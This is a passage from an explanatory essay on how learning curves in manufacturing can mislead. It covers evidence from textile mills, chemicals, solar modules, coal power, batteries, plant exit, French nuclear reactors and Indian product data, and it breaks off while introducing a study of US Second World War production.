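Inventions also mattered over the nineteenth century as a whole. A weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much comparable cloth per hour as one in 1802, using seven or eight power looms instead of a single handloom. Bessen used patents, manuals and measurements on working museum looms to estimate what each major invention contributed, and checked the estimates against the performance of large mills. The inventions alone could not account for most of the shift toward using less labor relative to capital. The published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), attributes most of this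 shift to better workers, who spent less time monitoring their looms.

Less monitoring could also mean less rest, so Lazonick and Brush's explanation remains possible. Immigrants who stayed longer may have had both more skill and less freedom to refuse a third loom. Records of individual workers can help tell these explanations apart, because skill should build up over a person's first months in the job, while a general increase in pace should affect new and experienced workers at the same time.

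Leunig assembled similar records for spinners at the Lyman Mills in Holyoke, Massachusetts, from 1903 to 1912. The mill paid them by the piece, so their hourly earnings indicate how much they produced. Adjusted for general changes in pay, earnings rose from about 9 cents an hour to 12 over a spinner's first two years and then leveled off.

Output could have risen because slow workers quit and fast ones stayed, even if no individual improved. Leunig therefore grouped spinners by how long they eventually stayed, and followed each group only over weeks in which none of its members left. Output still rose in every group, and the workers who stayed longest had not started out faster than those who left early. However, 6 of 27 workers with at least two years' service showed little or no improvement.

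These spinners did learn, but their improvement ended after two years, so it could not sustain decades of growth in a stable workforce. Even replacing an all-beginner staff with experienced spinners would have raised output per hour by only a third, whereas growth of 2% a year for 21 years, about the length of David's period at Lowell, comes to 52%. Weaving may have offered more room for learning than spinning, but longer stays alone would probably not have been enough to produce that growth.

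Greater skill did not necessarily lower costs at Lyman Mills either. The mill gave experienced spinners more machines and paid everyone the same piece rates. Two beginners, each with half the machines and half the pay, could replace one experienced worker at the same cost per unit. The beginners would have taken more hours per unit, so a learning curve based on hours could show a gain that did not appear in unit costs.

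### Research at a chemical producer

In the cases so far, people on the factory floor could have produced much of the improvement, but at a chemical company the most important work may take place in a laboratory. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company. They had two and a half years of detailed cost and research records for each product, and could ask employees why costs had fallen.

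Cost and production experience were most strongly related for products targeted by specific initiatives, particularly process research, which looks for cheaper ways to make an existing product. If production had revealed the problems that this research solved, the learning curve would still have reflected experience indirectly. But Sinclair and colleagues found that experience generally neither prompted nor guided the research.

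Past output nevertheless predicted falling costs, because it was related to the output the company expected in future. Suppose a research project costs R and would cut a product's unit cost c by a fraction x. If the company expects to make F more units, and we ignore interest, the project pays for itself when

x·c·F > R

If a chemical costs $10 a kilogram, a project that would cut this by 5% saves 50 cents on each kilogram, so spending $100,000 on it makes sense only if the company expects to sell more than 200,000 kilograms. The company will often expect this of a product that has already sold a million kilograms, but probably not of one that has sold 50,000. It therefore funds research on the bigger seller, and that product's cost falls. An analyst who sees only costs and past output would conclude that the company had learned from making the first million kilograms.

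The missing factor here is an expectation about the future, which production records don't show. Current output may not capture it, because a product can be selling well just before the company replaces it. A time trend shared by all products would not capture it either, because the expectation differs between products made in the same year.

If this explanation is right, a government's credible promise to buy a product for many years could make research worthwhile and so lower the product's cost before the manufacturer has made any. A single large order with no further purchases expected would add as much to cumulative output but give the manufacturer much less reason to invest in research.

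The evidence covers one company over two and a half years, which is a short time to observe learning. If a product had been in steady production for ten years, its cumulative output would grow by only 25% over the period. With a true learning rate of 20%, its cost would fall by about 7%, and a single research project could easily have a larger effect. The finding that experience did not guide the research also depends partly on the judgment of employees, who may not have known where an idea originated. Still, Sinclair and colleagues could observe the research itself, while most learning-curve studies have data only on output and cost.

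Technologies that improve before anyone sells them provide a simpler test, because there is no commercial output to learn from. In *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (2015), Funk and Magee examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved substantially before they were sold. They traced the improvements to new materials, process changes and smaller features, all from deliberate research.

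These cases show that rapid progress does not require commercial production, but they cannot show how much production contributes once it begins and problems such as defects, delays and wasted material become important. Researchers also make prototypes, so they gain some practical experience that production figures leave out.

### When research depends on experience

Defenders of learning by doing can reply that research and production often depend on each other. Engineers may not know which step wastes the most material until a plant has run for a while, and a new process may need months of adjustment on the factory floor. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) call for more detailed accounts of how learning from production complements other sources of knowledge. At the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, according to Chicago Booth, a business school, assembly teams wrote problems on whiteboards,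 and managers visited about every two weeks to work out solutions with them. The teams found these problems by building cars, even though solving them took deliberate effort.

If research depends on experience in this way, adding research spending to a regression is not enough to solve the problem. The usual equation assumes that a dollar of research saves the same percentage of cost no matter how much the plant has produced, so it would credit research with savings that also required production. The equation needs another term that lets the benefit of research vary with experience.

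Estimating that term requires records of when each research project began, what it cost, what prompted it and how much it saved. It also requires the company's sales forecasts from the time, so that an analyst can compare products with similar prospects but different amounts of past production. The most useful cases are products whose past output differs from their expected output.

| Situation | If production experience lowers cost | If expected output lowers cost by prompting research |
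|---|---|---|
| A new product with large orders ahead | Cost falls only after production begins | Cost can fall before production begins |
| An unexpected order that will not recur | Cost falls as the plant fills the order | Cost changes little |
| An old product that the firm will soon drop | Cost keeps falling slowly while production continues | Research stops and cost levels off |

If experience and research work together, a research project should save more after an unexpected order than an equally expensive project would have saved before it. Such an order adds to experience without changing the forecast, so the extra saving could not come from a stronger incentive to do research.

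## What happens when input prices change or prices stand in for costs?

A product can become cheaper to make without any research or change in the factory if a supplier charges less for a material. Suppose a unit costs 100, of which a material accounts for 40. If the price of the material halves, the unit costs 80. If the firm's cumulative output doubled over the same period, its learning curve would show a learning rate of 20%, although nobody had learned anything. If the material returned to its old price during the next doubling, the unit would cost 100 again, and a line fitted to all three points would show no learning.

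A stable input price flattens the learning curve, as does any part of cost that falls slowly. Suppose a unit initially costs 100, of which 40 is material. If the material cost stays at 40 while the firm cuts its other costs by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the first doubling lowers total cost by 12% and the tenth by only about 3%.

A separate problem arises when analysts fit curves to selling prices, as BCG did with semiconductors, because firms keep their costs secret. Suppose a unit costs 100 and sells for 150. While cumulative output doubles, cost falls by 10% and new competitors force the seller's markup down from 50% to 30%. The price falls to 117, or by 22%, more than twice the fall in cost. In general, if the ratio of price to cost falls at a rate k per year and cumulative output grows at a rate g, then

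exponent fitted to prices = exponent fitted to costs + k/g

This bias has the same form as the one from outside progress in Nordhaus's model, but its sign reverses if a shortage lets sellers raise their margins. Subsidies also change the price buyers pay, which falls when a subsidy begins and rises when it ends, even if the cost of production stays the same.

### Solar modules for satellites and for the ground

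These effects can be large, as early solar module prices show. In *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions in a Carbon-free Energy Technology?*, Nemet (2006) calculated how much seven technical factors, such as plant size and the price of silicon, contributed to the fall in module prices. Prices fell by two-thirds from 1975 to 1979, and the seven factors explained less than half of that decline.

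Satellites took 96% of the market in 1974, but by 1979 buyers on the ground, such as operators of marine buoys and telecommunications relays, accounted for 64%. Satellite modules sold for about 2.5 times as much per watt as those sold for use on the ground. Even if neither price had changed, a shift of this size would have cut the average price by 37%. Nemet estimates that the shift, together with the price difference, accounts for $22 of the $28 per watt that the technical factors left unexplained.

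Part of that difference reflected quality. Satellite modules had to work for perhaps 20 years without maintenance, while the target for modules on the ground was 5 years by the 1980s, so manufacturers could use cheaper materials and simpler assembly. Part of it may have been profit, because a satellite operator with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would pay more than the owner of a buoy. Competition also increased, from two American firms selling modules for use on the ground in the early 1970s to about 20 in 1978. Anyone who fits a learning curve to average prices attributes all of these effects to making more modules.

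The estimated learning rate also depends on the choice of price data. Nemet compared the two most comprehensive surveys of world module prices and found a learning rate of 26% in one and 17% in the other. The surveys differed most in the early years.

### Splitting cost into its parts

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by building an equation for cost from engineering data, instead of inferring causes from a curve. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, did this for solar modules made from crystalline silicon. They used costs because prices also reflect competition. Their equation amounts to

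cost per watt = (silicon price × silicon used + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

The terms in the first bracket are amounts per module. Plant costs include labor, electricity, maintenance and depreciation, and they fall as the plant gets larger. Watts per module depend on the module's area and its efficiency, the share of sunlight it converts into electricity. Yield is the share of production that is free of faults.

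Dividing a fall in cost among these factors is harder than it looks, because they multiply one another. If a material costs 40 per unit, and both its price and the quantity used halve, its cost falls to 10. Whichever change the analyst counts first appears to save 20 and the other only 10. Kavlak and colleagues solve this by using logarithms. For a factor to which a cost component is proportional,

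contribution = M·ln(new value / old value)

M = (C2 − C1)/(ln C2 − ln C1)

where C1 and C2 are the component's cost at the start and end of the period, and M is a kind of average of the two. In the example M is 21.6, so each halving contributes a saving of 15. For solar modules, the cost of silicon fell from $10.88 per watt in 1980 to $0.56 in 2001, which makes M $3.48. The price of silicon fell from $126 to $36 a kilogram, and the logarithm of that ratio is −1.25. Cheaper silicon therefore saved about $4.40 per watt, or 18% of the total fall of $24.99.

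The table gives the results for all the factors. Total module cost, in 2015 dollars, fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

| Factor | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 | Share of the fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials per unit of area | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
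| Silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The price of silicon was a substantial confound before 2001 and apparently a small one afterward. But the second figure compares only the two end years, so it misses a surge in silicon prices during a shortage between 2005 and 2008. Prices had fallen back by 2012. A learning curve that ended during the shortage would have understated the longer-term decline in module costs, and one that began during it would have overstated it.

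Decompositions also depend on their assumptions. For 1980 to 2001, Nemet attributed 43% of the fall to plant size, 30% to efficiency and 12% to the price of silicon. Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to plant size over the same years. Nemet assumed that every kind of cost falls as plants grow, and that average plant output had risen about 110-fold, from 125 kilowatts a year to 14 megawatts. Kavlak and colleagues applied economies of scale only to plant costs. They also measured plant size in modules per year, which rose less than fivefold, to avoid counting the gain in efficiency twice. Their approach is more careful, but both studies rely on sparse data for 1980, and with estimates ranging from 8% to 43%, the contribution of plant size is not well measured.

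An engineering equation shows what changed in the product or the factory but not why. Kavlak and colleagues therefore also assigned each change to research, learning by doing or economies of scale. They credited research with the gains in efficiency, wafer area and silicon use, which account for half of the fall in cost before 2001. Learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from routine production, was probably the main cause of higher yields, but those contributed only 7%. They concede that it may also have helped reduce silicon use. The ranking of causes stayed much the same when they assigned the changes in other ways, but every version relies on their judgment about where improvements came from.

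Nemet reached a similar conclusion about learning, partly because firms with little production experience had built large plants. The German firm Q-Cells started making solar cells in 2001 with a capacity of 12 megawatts a year and reached 50 megawatts within two years. Nemet argues that in such expansions, the ability to raise money and take risks mattered more than experience.

### Coal, where the fuel price set a floor

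Solar modules need no fuel. For coal-fired electricity, the price of an input is a large part of the cost for as long as the plant runs. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the average American cost from 1882 to 2006 with the equation

cost per kWh = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport)/(energy content × efficiency) + yearly payment for the plant/yearly output

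Here kWh stands for kilowatt-hour, and efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity. The yearly payment depends on the construction cost and the interest rate. Yearly output depends on the capacity factor, which is actual production as a share of what the plant could produce at full power all year.

Cost fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose 57% by 2006. A negative share in the table means the factor pushed cost in the opposite direction.

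| Factor | Share of the fall, 1902–1970 | Share of the rise, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 55% | 1% |
| Capacity factor | 26% | −5% |
| Construction cost | 12% | 88% |
| Operation and maintenance | 11% | 10% |
| Transport of coal | 3% | −16% |
| Coal price | −2% | −5% |
| Energy content of coal | −4% | 14% |
| Interest rate | −1% | 13% |

The rise in the capacity factor, which accounts for a quarter of the early fall, had little to do with learning to build or run plants. Early electricity demand came largely from street lighting, so plants stood idle for much of the day. As customers found other uses for electricity, the same equipment produced more.

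Construction costs fell until about 1970 and then doubled by 1987. Part of the increase came from new pollution laws. McNerney and colleagues cite estimates that sulfur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Much of the rise remains unexplained. Since the industry kept building plants, its cumulative output rose throughout, so a curve fitted to the years after 1970 would make it look as if experience made plants more expensive.

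The price of coal contributed little to either long-run change, yet between 1968 and 1978 it raised the cost of electricity by 64% on its own. McNerney and colleagues found no long-term trend in the price, and their tests could not rule out a random walk. They argue that a traded commodity should behave this way, because if everyone could foresee a large price rise, traders would buy coal in advance and raise its price immediately. The statistical evidence for a random walk is weaker than the evidence against a trend, because the data are also consistent with a price that takes about 15 years to make up half of any departure from its average.

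Early plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, so engineers could cut fuel costs greatly even if coal got no cheaper. Average efficiency has been between 32% and 34% since about 1960, and raising it from 33% to 43% would lower the fuel cost per kWh by only 23%. Fuel would therefore set what McNerney and colleagues call a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of electricity, even if construction became much cheaper. Extrapolating a learning curve fitted to data from before 1960 would miss that floor.

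### Batteries in the 2020s

Lithium-ion batteries use expensive materials, and their makers keep costs secret. Our World in Data calculates that the price of battery cells has fallen by an average of 19% with each doubling of capacity. Cells sold for about $9,200 per kWh in 1991 and $78 in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*.

In 2022, after a steep rise in the price of lithium, the research firm BloombergNEF recorded the first increase in average battery pack prices since its survey began in 2010, of about 7%. A year later the average fell to a record low of $139 per kWh. Producers gained experience in both years, so experience cannot explain the rise, and some of the later fall occurred because material prices fell back.

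Manufacturers also changed what they put into batteries. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) report in *Drive Down the Cost* that lithium iron phosphate batteries, which avoid costly nickel and cobalt, went from 6% of the market in 2020 to 40% in 2023. This kind of shift lowers the average price even if no type of battery becomes cheaper, much as the average price of solar modules fell when their main use moved from satellites to the ground. Buyers still benefit, but their batteries store less energy for their weight.

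Barwick and colleagues set out to measure how much battery makers had learned from production, using electric car sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Since they could not observe battery costs, they worked backward from the price of each car:

car price = battery cost + battery maker's margin + cost of the rest of the car + carmaker's margin

They estimated the carmaker's margin from how strongly buyers responded to price, and the battery maker's from a model of bargaining between the two firms. They then modeled the remaining battery cost as a function of the supplier's cumulative output, battery type, the lithium price, plant size and a time trend.

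Efficient suppliers win more orders, so low costs could raise cumulative output. Barwick and colleagues therefore used differences in government policy. A supplier whose batteries went into cars sold in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. Chinese suppliers also gained experience faster for such reasons between 2016 and 2019, when China limited its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic firms.

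The estimated learning rate fell as they allowed for more factors.

| Factors in the equation besides the supplier's experience | Learning exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Battery type and lithium price | 0.203 | 13% |
| The same, plus a time trend | 0.135 | 9% |
| The same, plus plant size | 0.137 | 9% |
| The same, plus the carmaker's own experience | 0.113 | 7.5% |

Most of the drop came with the time trend, which represents technical progress across the industry. Every version of the equation included the lithium price, so the table cannot show how much difference it made. Lithium prices in these data averaged 90% above their 2011 level, so leaving them out could well have hidden some learning instead of exaggerating it.

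The final estimate of 7.5% is much lower than the 20–28% that Barwick and colleagues cite from studies of industry totals, but its standard error of 0.052 means the data are compatible with learning rates from about 1% to 14%. The equation also adds its terms instead of multiplying them, so the 7.5% strictly applies to the part of cost that depends on experience and does not translate directly into a percentage of total cost.

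Margins affected the estimated level of cost more than the slope of the learning curve. In the preferred estimate, battery makers' margins were about $117 per kWh, which is large compared with pack prices of around $200 near the end of the period. But varying the suppliers' assumed bargaining power from none to equal with the carmakers' only moved the learning rate between 6.7% and 8.7%. A large but stable margin raises the whole curve without making it much steeper.

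In a revised version, Barwick and colleagues put the learning rate at 9.2%. In the first version, industry-wide technical progress explained 40% of the fall in battery prices from 2014 to 2020 and learning explained 36%. In the revision, learning explains 42% and technology 34%, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University research center on China's economy. Experience has a substantial effect in both versions, but which cause was larger evidently depends on details of the model.

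Two features of the method complicate the comparison with industry-wide curves. The estimate describes what a supplier gains from its own output, and Barwick and colleagues could not separate learning shared across the world from the time trend because the two moved so closely together. If battery makers learned much from one another, the trend contains some of that learning, and 7.5% or 9.2% is too low for the whole industry. But subsidies also raise the sales a supplier expects in future, which makes research more worthwhile, as Sinclair and colleagues found in chemicals, so some of the measured effect could come from research that the subsidies prompted. When Barwick and colleagues added each supplier's patents to the equation, the learning estimate hardly changed but became much less precise.

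Evidence on wind turbines is even more scattered. Nemet cites a 2003 study that attributed 60% of turbine cost reductions to economies of scale. Covert and Sweeney (2022), whose results Barwick and colleagues quote, put the learning rate for 2000 to 2019 between 14% and 29%, also without direct data on costs. The wind series among the 51 technologies that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested gives a rate of only about 5%. The periods and methods differ too much to say how much of the gap comes from input prices, margins or larger turbines.

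### When cheaper inputs belong in the curve

One objection to these adjustments is that inputs sometimes become cheaper because the industry that buys them has grown. Until the early 2000s, chipmakers bought most of the world's purified silicon and solar firms used wafers that the chipmakers had rejected, so Nemet treats the fall in the price of silicon as a benefit from the computer industry. But solar demand overtook demand from chipmakers around 2006, and by 2012 solar cells took about 90% of production. Silicon producers had built new capacity mainly for solar firms, so lower prices after the shortage were partly a result of solar growth. That growth had also led to the shortage. A larger industry can therefore make its inputs more expensive for several years before it makes them cheaper.

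The share of an input-price saving that belongs in an industry's learning curve depends on how much of the input the industry buys. Suppose the supplier of a material has a true learning rate of 20%, and the material makes up 40% of the final product's cost. If the industry has bought 90% of all the material ever made, doubling its total purchases raises the supplier's cumulative output by 90%. The material becomes about 19% cheaper, and the product's cost falls by 7.5%. If the industry has bought only 5%, the same doubling makes the material less than 2% cheaper, and the product's cost falls by about 0.6%. Any larger fall in the input price must have a cause other than the industry's purchases.

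How an input's price changes also depends on the kind of input. McNerney and colleagues point out that processing accounts for most of the cost of purified silicon, so it can become cheaper as producers improve their methods. The price of coal depends more on scarcity and trading, and a century of growth in electricity production did not bring it down. Lithium and nickel come from mines but also need processing, so their prices could follow either pattern.

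An industry-wide curve may therefore include cheaper inputs if it is used to estimate how the product's cost would change as the whole industry expands, and if the industry buys enough to affect its suppliers' costs. It should exclude them if it is used to estimate what one firm would gain from making more, since a single firm's orders seldom change the world price of a material. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a firm can also learn to buy better. SCCEI's summary lists wasting less lithium, nickel and cobalt and finding more efficient sources of materials among the benefits of production experience.

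Growth can also reduce margins, because a larger market attracts competitors. A government that wants cheap batteries may not care whether the price falls because of lower costs or lower profits, but lower profits can reduce the price only by a limited amount. If competition eliminates a 30% markup over cost, the price falls by 23%, and after that it can fall only as fast as cost does.

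## How does the exit of firms and products distort the curve?

Competition can also lower an industry's average cost by driving out the highest-cost producers. Suppose three firms have constant unit costs of 12, 10 and 8. The firm with a cost of 12 closes after the first year and the firm with a cost of 10 closes after the second, and their buyers move to the remaining firms. The industry's average cost falls to 8 even though no firm has reduced its own.

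| Year | Output of each remaining firm | Average unit cost | Cumulative output of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 100 | 10 | 300 |
| 2 | 150, 150 | 9 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 8 | 1,200 |

Average cost falls by 20% over two doublings, so a curve fitted to the industry's totals shows a learning rate of about 10%, although no firm has learned anything. Buyers get a cheaper product, but the average cannot fall below 8, the cost of the lowest-cost firm. Extra orders might even delay the fall. If a government had bought enough in the second year to keep all three firms equally busy, average cost would have stayed at 10.

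Selection occurs when high-cost firms close, when products and technologies fail too early to leave cost records, and when researchers publish clear cost declines but not flat or rising curves. All three usually make experience seem to reduce costs more than it does. Economists have measured the first in some detail, but the size of the other two is largely guesswork.

### Following the same plants

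An analyst who has records for each plant can compare each plant's costs with its own earlier costs. The usual method gives every plant its own constant in the regression, known as a *fixed effect*, which absorbs any permanent difference between plants. In the example, this correctly gives a learning rate of zero.

Plant records are not enough without that step. In the example, the average cost is 10 among firms that have made 100 units, 9 among those that have made 250, and 8 for the only one to reach 850. The more experienced firms have lower costs because high-cost firms exit before they become experienced.

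The bias can return if the analyst keeps only the plants with complete records. Suppose four plants each start with a unit cost of 10. While their cumulative output doubles, bad luck raises the cost of two plants to 11 and good luck lowers the cost of the other two to 9, so the average is still 10. If the two unlucky plants then close and the analyst drops them, the survivors appear to have a learning rate of 10%. Keeping the closed plants in the data corrects the error, but only if they stayed open long enough for their higher costs to be recorded.

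Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, review several studies in which less productive plants were more likely to close, even after allowing for their size and age. They also report that part of any change in a plant's productivity tends to be temporary. If the survivors' costs were low partly through luck, those costs will drift back up, and a study that begins just after a wave of closures will understate learning rather than overstate it.

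Some plants may instead close because they learn slowly. The learning rate estimated from the survivors is then accurate for them but too high to use in deciding whether to open a new plant, which might also learn slowly.

### How much of an industry's progress comes from exit?

Economists divide an industry's progress into changes within plants and changes in which plants do the producing. The method that Foster and colleagues used works on productivity, but it can be rewritten for unit cost. Let c be a plant's cost, s its share of output and C the industry average, with 1 and 2 marking the start and end of the period. Then

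C2 − C1 = W + R + N − X

- W, improvement within surviving plants, is the sum of s1·(c2 − c1)
- R, shifts in output among surviving plants, is the sum of (s2 − s1)·(c2 − C1)
- N, entry, is the sum of s2·(c2 − C1) over new plants
- X, exit, is the sum of s1·(c1 − C1) over plants that closed

Between the first and second years of the example, W is zero. The firm that closed had a third of output and a cost 2 above the average, so its exit lowers the average by 0.67. The lowest-cost firm's share grows from a third to a half, which lowers the average by another 0.33.

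The share of productivity growth due to entry and exit varies widely. In *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2015) calculate from the results of Foster and colleagues that it averaged 25% in American manufacturing over three five-year periods between 1977 and 1992. They contrast this with the 72% that Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and Zhang found using the same method in China between 1998 and 2007. In their own analysis of Chile and South Korea, entry and exit contributed less than 25% on average when the economy was growing slowly, but 37–58% when it was growing by at least 4% a year per person of working age. The difference came from how productive the entering and exiting plants were, since their market shares did not change consistently.

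For a rough illustration, suppose an industry's totals give a learning rate of 20%, and entry and exit account for a quarter of the fall in the logarithm of cost. Removing that quarter lowers the learning exponent from 0.32 to 0.24 and the learning rate to about 15%. If the share were instead the Chinese 72%, the learning rate would be about 6%.

These corrections could be too small, because the remaining progress includes shifts in output among surviving plants as well as improvement within them. In Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* finds a much larger role for such shifts than other methods do. It also estimates that those methods mismeasure the contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years.

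On the other hand, the entry term includes some real learning. If a plant opens in the first year with a cost of 10 and lowers it to 8 by the fifth, the drop from 10 to 8 is learning. But an analyst who compares the industry before the plant opened with the industry in the fifth year counts the plant's whole advantage as entry. Partly for this reason, Foster and colleagues found that the contribution of entry and exit grows with the length of the period. The Chinese period was nearly twice as long as the American ones, which exaggerates the contrast between the two countries. The entry term may also include learning by older plants, because new plants may use methods that the older ones worked out.

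Firm exit cannot explain the curves for the B-17 or the L-1011, because each curve uses data from a single manufacturer. It could affect curves fitted to industry-wide averages, such as Lieberman's for chemicals or the usual ones for solar modules. But the productivity studies cover manufacturing as a whole, and their percentages do not apply to any particular product.

### Technologies that became more expensive

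Following individual plants does not correct for the omission of forgotten technologies that never became cheap. Clancy suggests that this omission affects even the common intuition that young technologies improve quickly and mature ones slowly. If half of all new technologies had a learning rate of 20% and the other half had a rate of zero, and only the first half sold in quantity, the published average would be 20%, while the average across all new technologies would be 10%. No one knows the real proportions, because the failures left few records.

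France's nuclear program provides some of the cost data that exit usually removes. France built 58 reactors of the same general type between 1971 and 1999. The government ordered them in batches and kept ordering after growth in electricity demand had slowed, so rising costs did not end the program early. Conditions for learning also looked unusually good, because one state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), managed all the construction under stable regulation.

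Even so, the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after inflation, according to Grubler (2009), *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*. The costs of individual reactors were still secret, so Grubler divided EDF's total annual spending among the reactors under construction, assuming that spending on each one rose to a peak and then fell. Other assumptions gave ratios between 3 and 4.2.

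In 2012 the French national audit office published construction costs for each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses them to compare the first pair with the last and finds an increase of only 1.5 times. That ratio depends on the choice of pairs, because the second-to-last pair cost nearly twice as much per kilowatt as the first. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) uses engineering costs obtained from EDF and finds that the cost per kilowatt more than doubled, from €920 in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000.

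| Source | Costs included | Late cost as a multiple of early cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grubler | Yearly spending, including interest during construction | About 3.5 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | Audited costs, without interest | 1.5 |
| Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel | Audited costs plus engineering, without interest | 2.4 |

Interest may explain part of the remaining gap, since average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first series of reactors to 126 for the last. The estimates agree that cost rose but disagree on how much. Going from 2 reactors to 58 takes almost five doublings, so if cost rose to 1.5 times its starting level, it increased by about 9% per doubling, and if it rose to 3.5 times, by about 29%.

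A rising cost curve may reflect changes in the reactors rather than the effect of experience. EDF moved from reactors of 900 megawatts to 1,300 and then about 1,450, and replaced a proven American design with a French one. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that cost increased with reactor size and with the total number of reactors already built, but fell by about 0.6% with each earlier reactor of the same type. This evidence for learning is fragile because they had only 29 pairs of reactors, size and total experience had a correlation of 0.87, and none of the effects differed significantly from zero in an ordinary regression. They obtained clear results only after combining the variables that moved together.

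Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel reached a similar conclusion using data that included American reactors. Experience lowered costs only when the same firm managed construction of the same model again. Costs were higher where there had been more nuclear patents, which they attribute to research that made reactors safer but more complex. Some learning therefore probably took place in France, but larger and more elaborate designs raised costs by more than learning lowered them.

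The choice of countries also matters. Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, point out that earlier studies covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, almost all of them in the United States and France. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey and colleagues reply that since the 1970s costs had clearly fallen in only one of the seven, South Korea, where the national utility supplied unaudited figures. They add that the early American demonstration reactors, whose costs did fall, were too small and too different to reveal much about later ones.

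More recent data add China as a second exception. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France, but had halved in China by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. They attribute the Chinese decline mainly to replacing imports with domestic parts, some of which cost half as much, and say that larger plants and experience cannot fully explain it. A study of only the United States and France would have been too pessimistic about China, so a selective set of cases can also bias the estimated learning rate downward.

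### Curves that nobody picked

A researcher who looks for a learning curve and finds that costs stayed flat may never publish the result. If that happens often, published learning rates are too high on average, but the extent of the problem is unknown. Some contrary results are published. *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of “learning by doing”* (Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew) lists a study by Schoots and colleagues (2008) that found no cost reduction in hydrogen production. French nuclear reactors attracted attention because their costs rose.

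Data collected for purposes other than studying learning can avoid this problem. Indian law required companies to disclose production and sales for each product, regardless of how its cost had changed. Dosi and colleagues used these records for more than 2,000 manufactured products from 1988 to 2012. They compared each firm's prices with its own cumulative output and found that prices fell with experience for many products but rose for quite a few. The table converts some of their estimates into price changes per doubling of cumulative output.

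| Product | Change in price per doubling of cumulative output |
|---|---|
| Washing machines | −23% |
| Refrigerators | −14% |
| Passenger cars | −11% |
| Detergents | −6% |
| Watches and watch parts | +12% |
| Generators | +35% |
| Material handling equipment | +52% |

Dosi and colleagues suspect that the products with rising prices were improving. Suppose a firm lowers the cost of a pump from 100 to 80, then replaces it with a better model that costs 130 at first and 104 later. The firm has cut the cost of each model by 20%, but records that list only "pumps" show an increase from 100 to 104. This distortion is the opposite of the one at the Liberty shipyards, where weak welds made productivity look better than it was.

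Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the records do not describe the products' features. Rising prices were more common in industries such as machinery, electronics and pharmaceuticals, where firms compete by introducing better products. Within each group of industries, prices tended to fall less or rise more at firms that spent more on research. In one visible case, the price of "CD/DVD" jumped in 2000, probably because a manufacturer had switched from CDs to DVDs.

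Growing profit margins are a less likely explanation. Among 1,620 single-product firms, whose costs could be observed, prices followed unit costs almost one for one. The adjustment for inflation is a more serious concern. Dosi and colleagues measured each price relative to its industry's average. This would remove any improvement shared equally by every firm in an industry, and a product whose price fell more slowly than the average would appear to become more expensive. Cumulative output also grew exponentially for every product they studied, so the falling prices are as hard to attribute to experience as those in other smoothly growing industries.

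## How much of the effect survives in stronger studies?

Researchers could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of time in the Indian records, because output grew too smoothly. A better study needs output that surges, stalls or collapses. Those changes must come from something other than the producer's own costs, such as a war or a change in policy. Researchers also need records of equipment and other inputs, and few studies meet all three requirements.

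### American war production

Lafond and colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War because it comes close to meeting the first two conditions. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, driven by events abroad rather than the price of weapons. In 1940, price was one of 12 criteria officials used to place contracts. By March 1942 they used three, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included. A War Department review board explained in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders also leveled off and then fell before the war ended, so the correlation between cumulative output and time was between 0.59 and 0.86. The comparable correlations in Lieberman's chemical data were all above 0.9.

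The team assembled three sets of data:

- 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, of which 124 come from aircraft plants, 5 from shipbuilding and 23 from Ford's archives
- an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives
- 10 monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches

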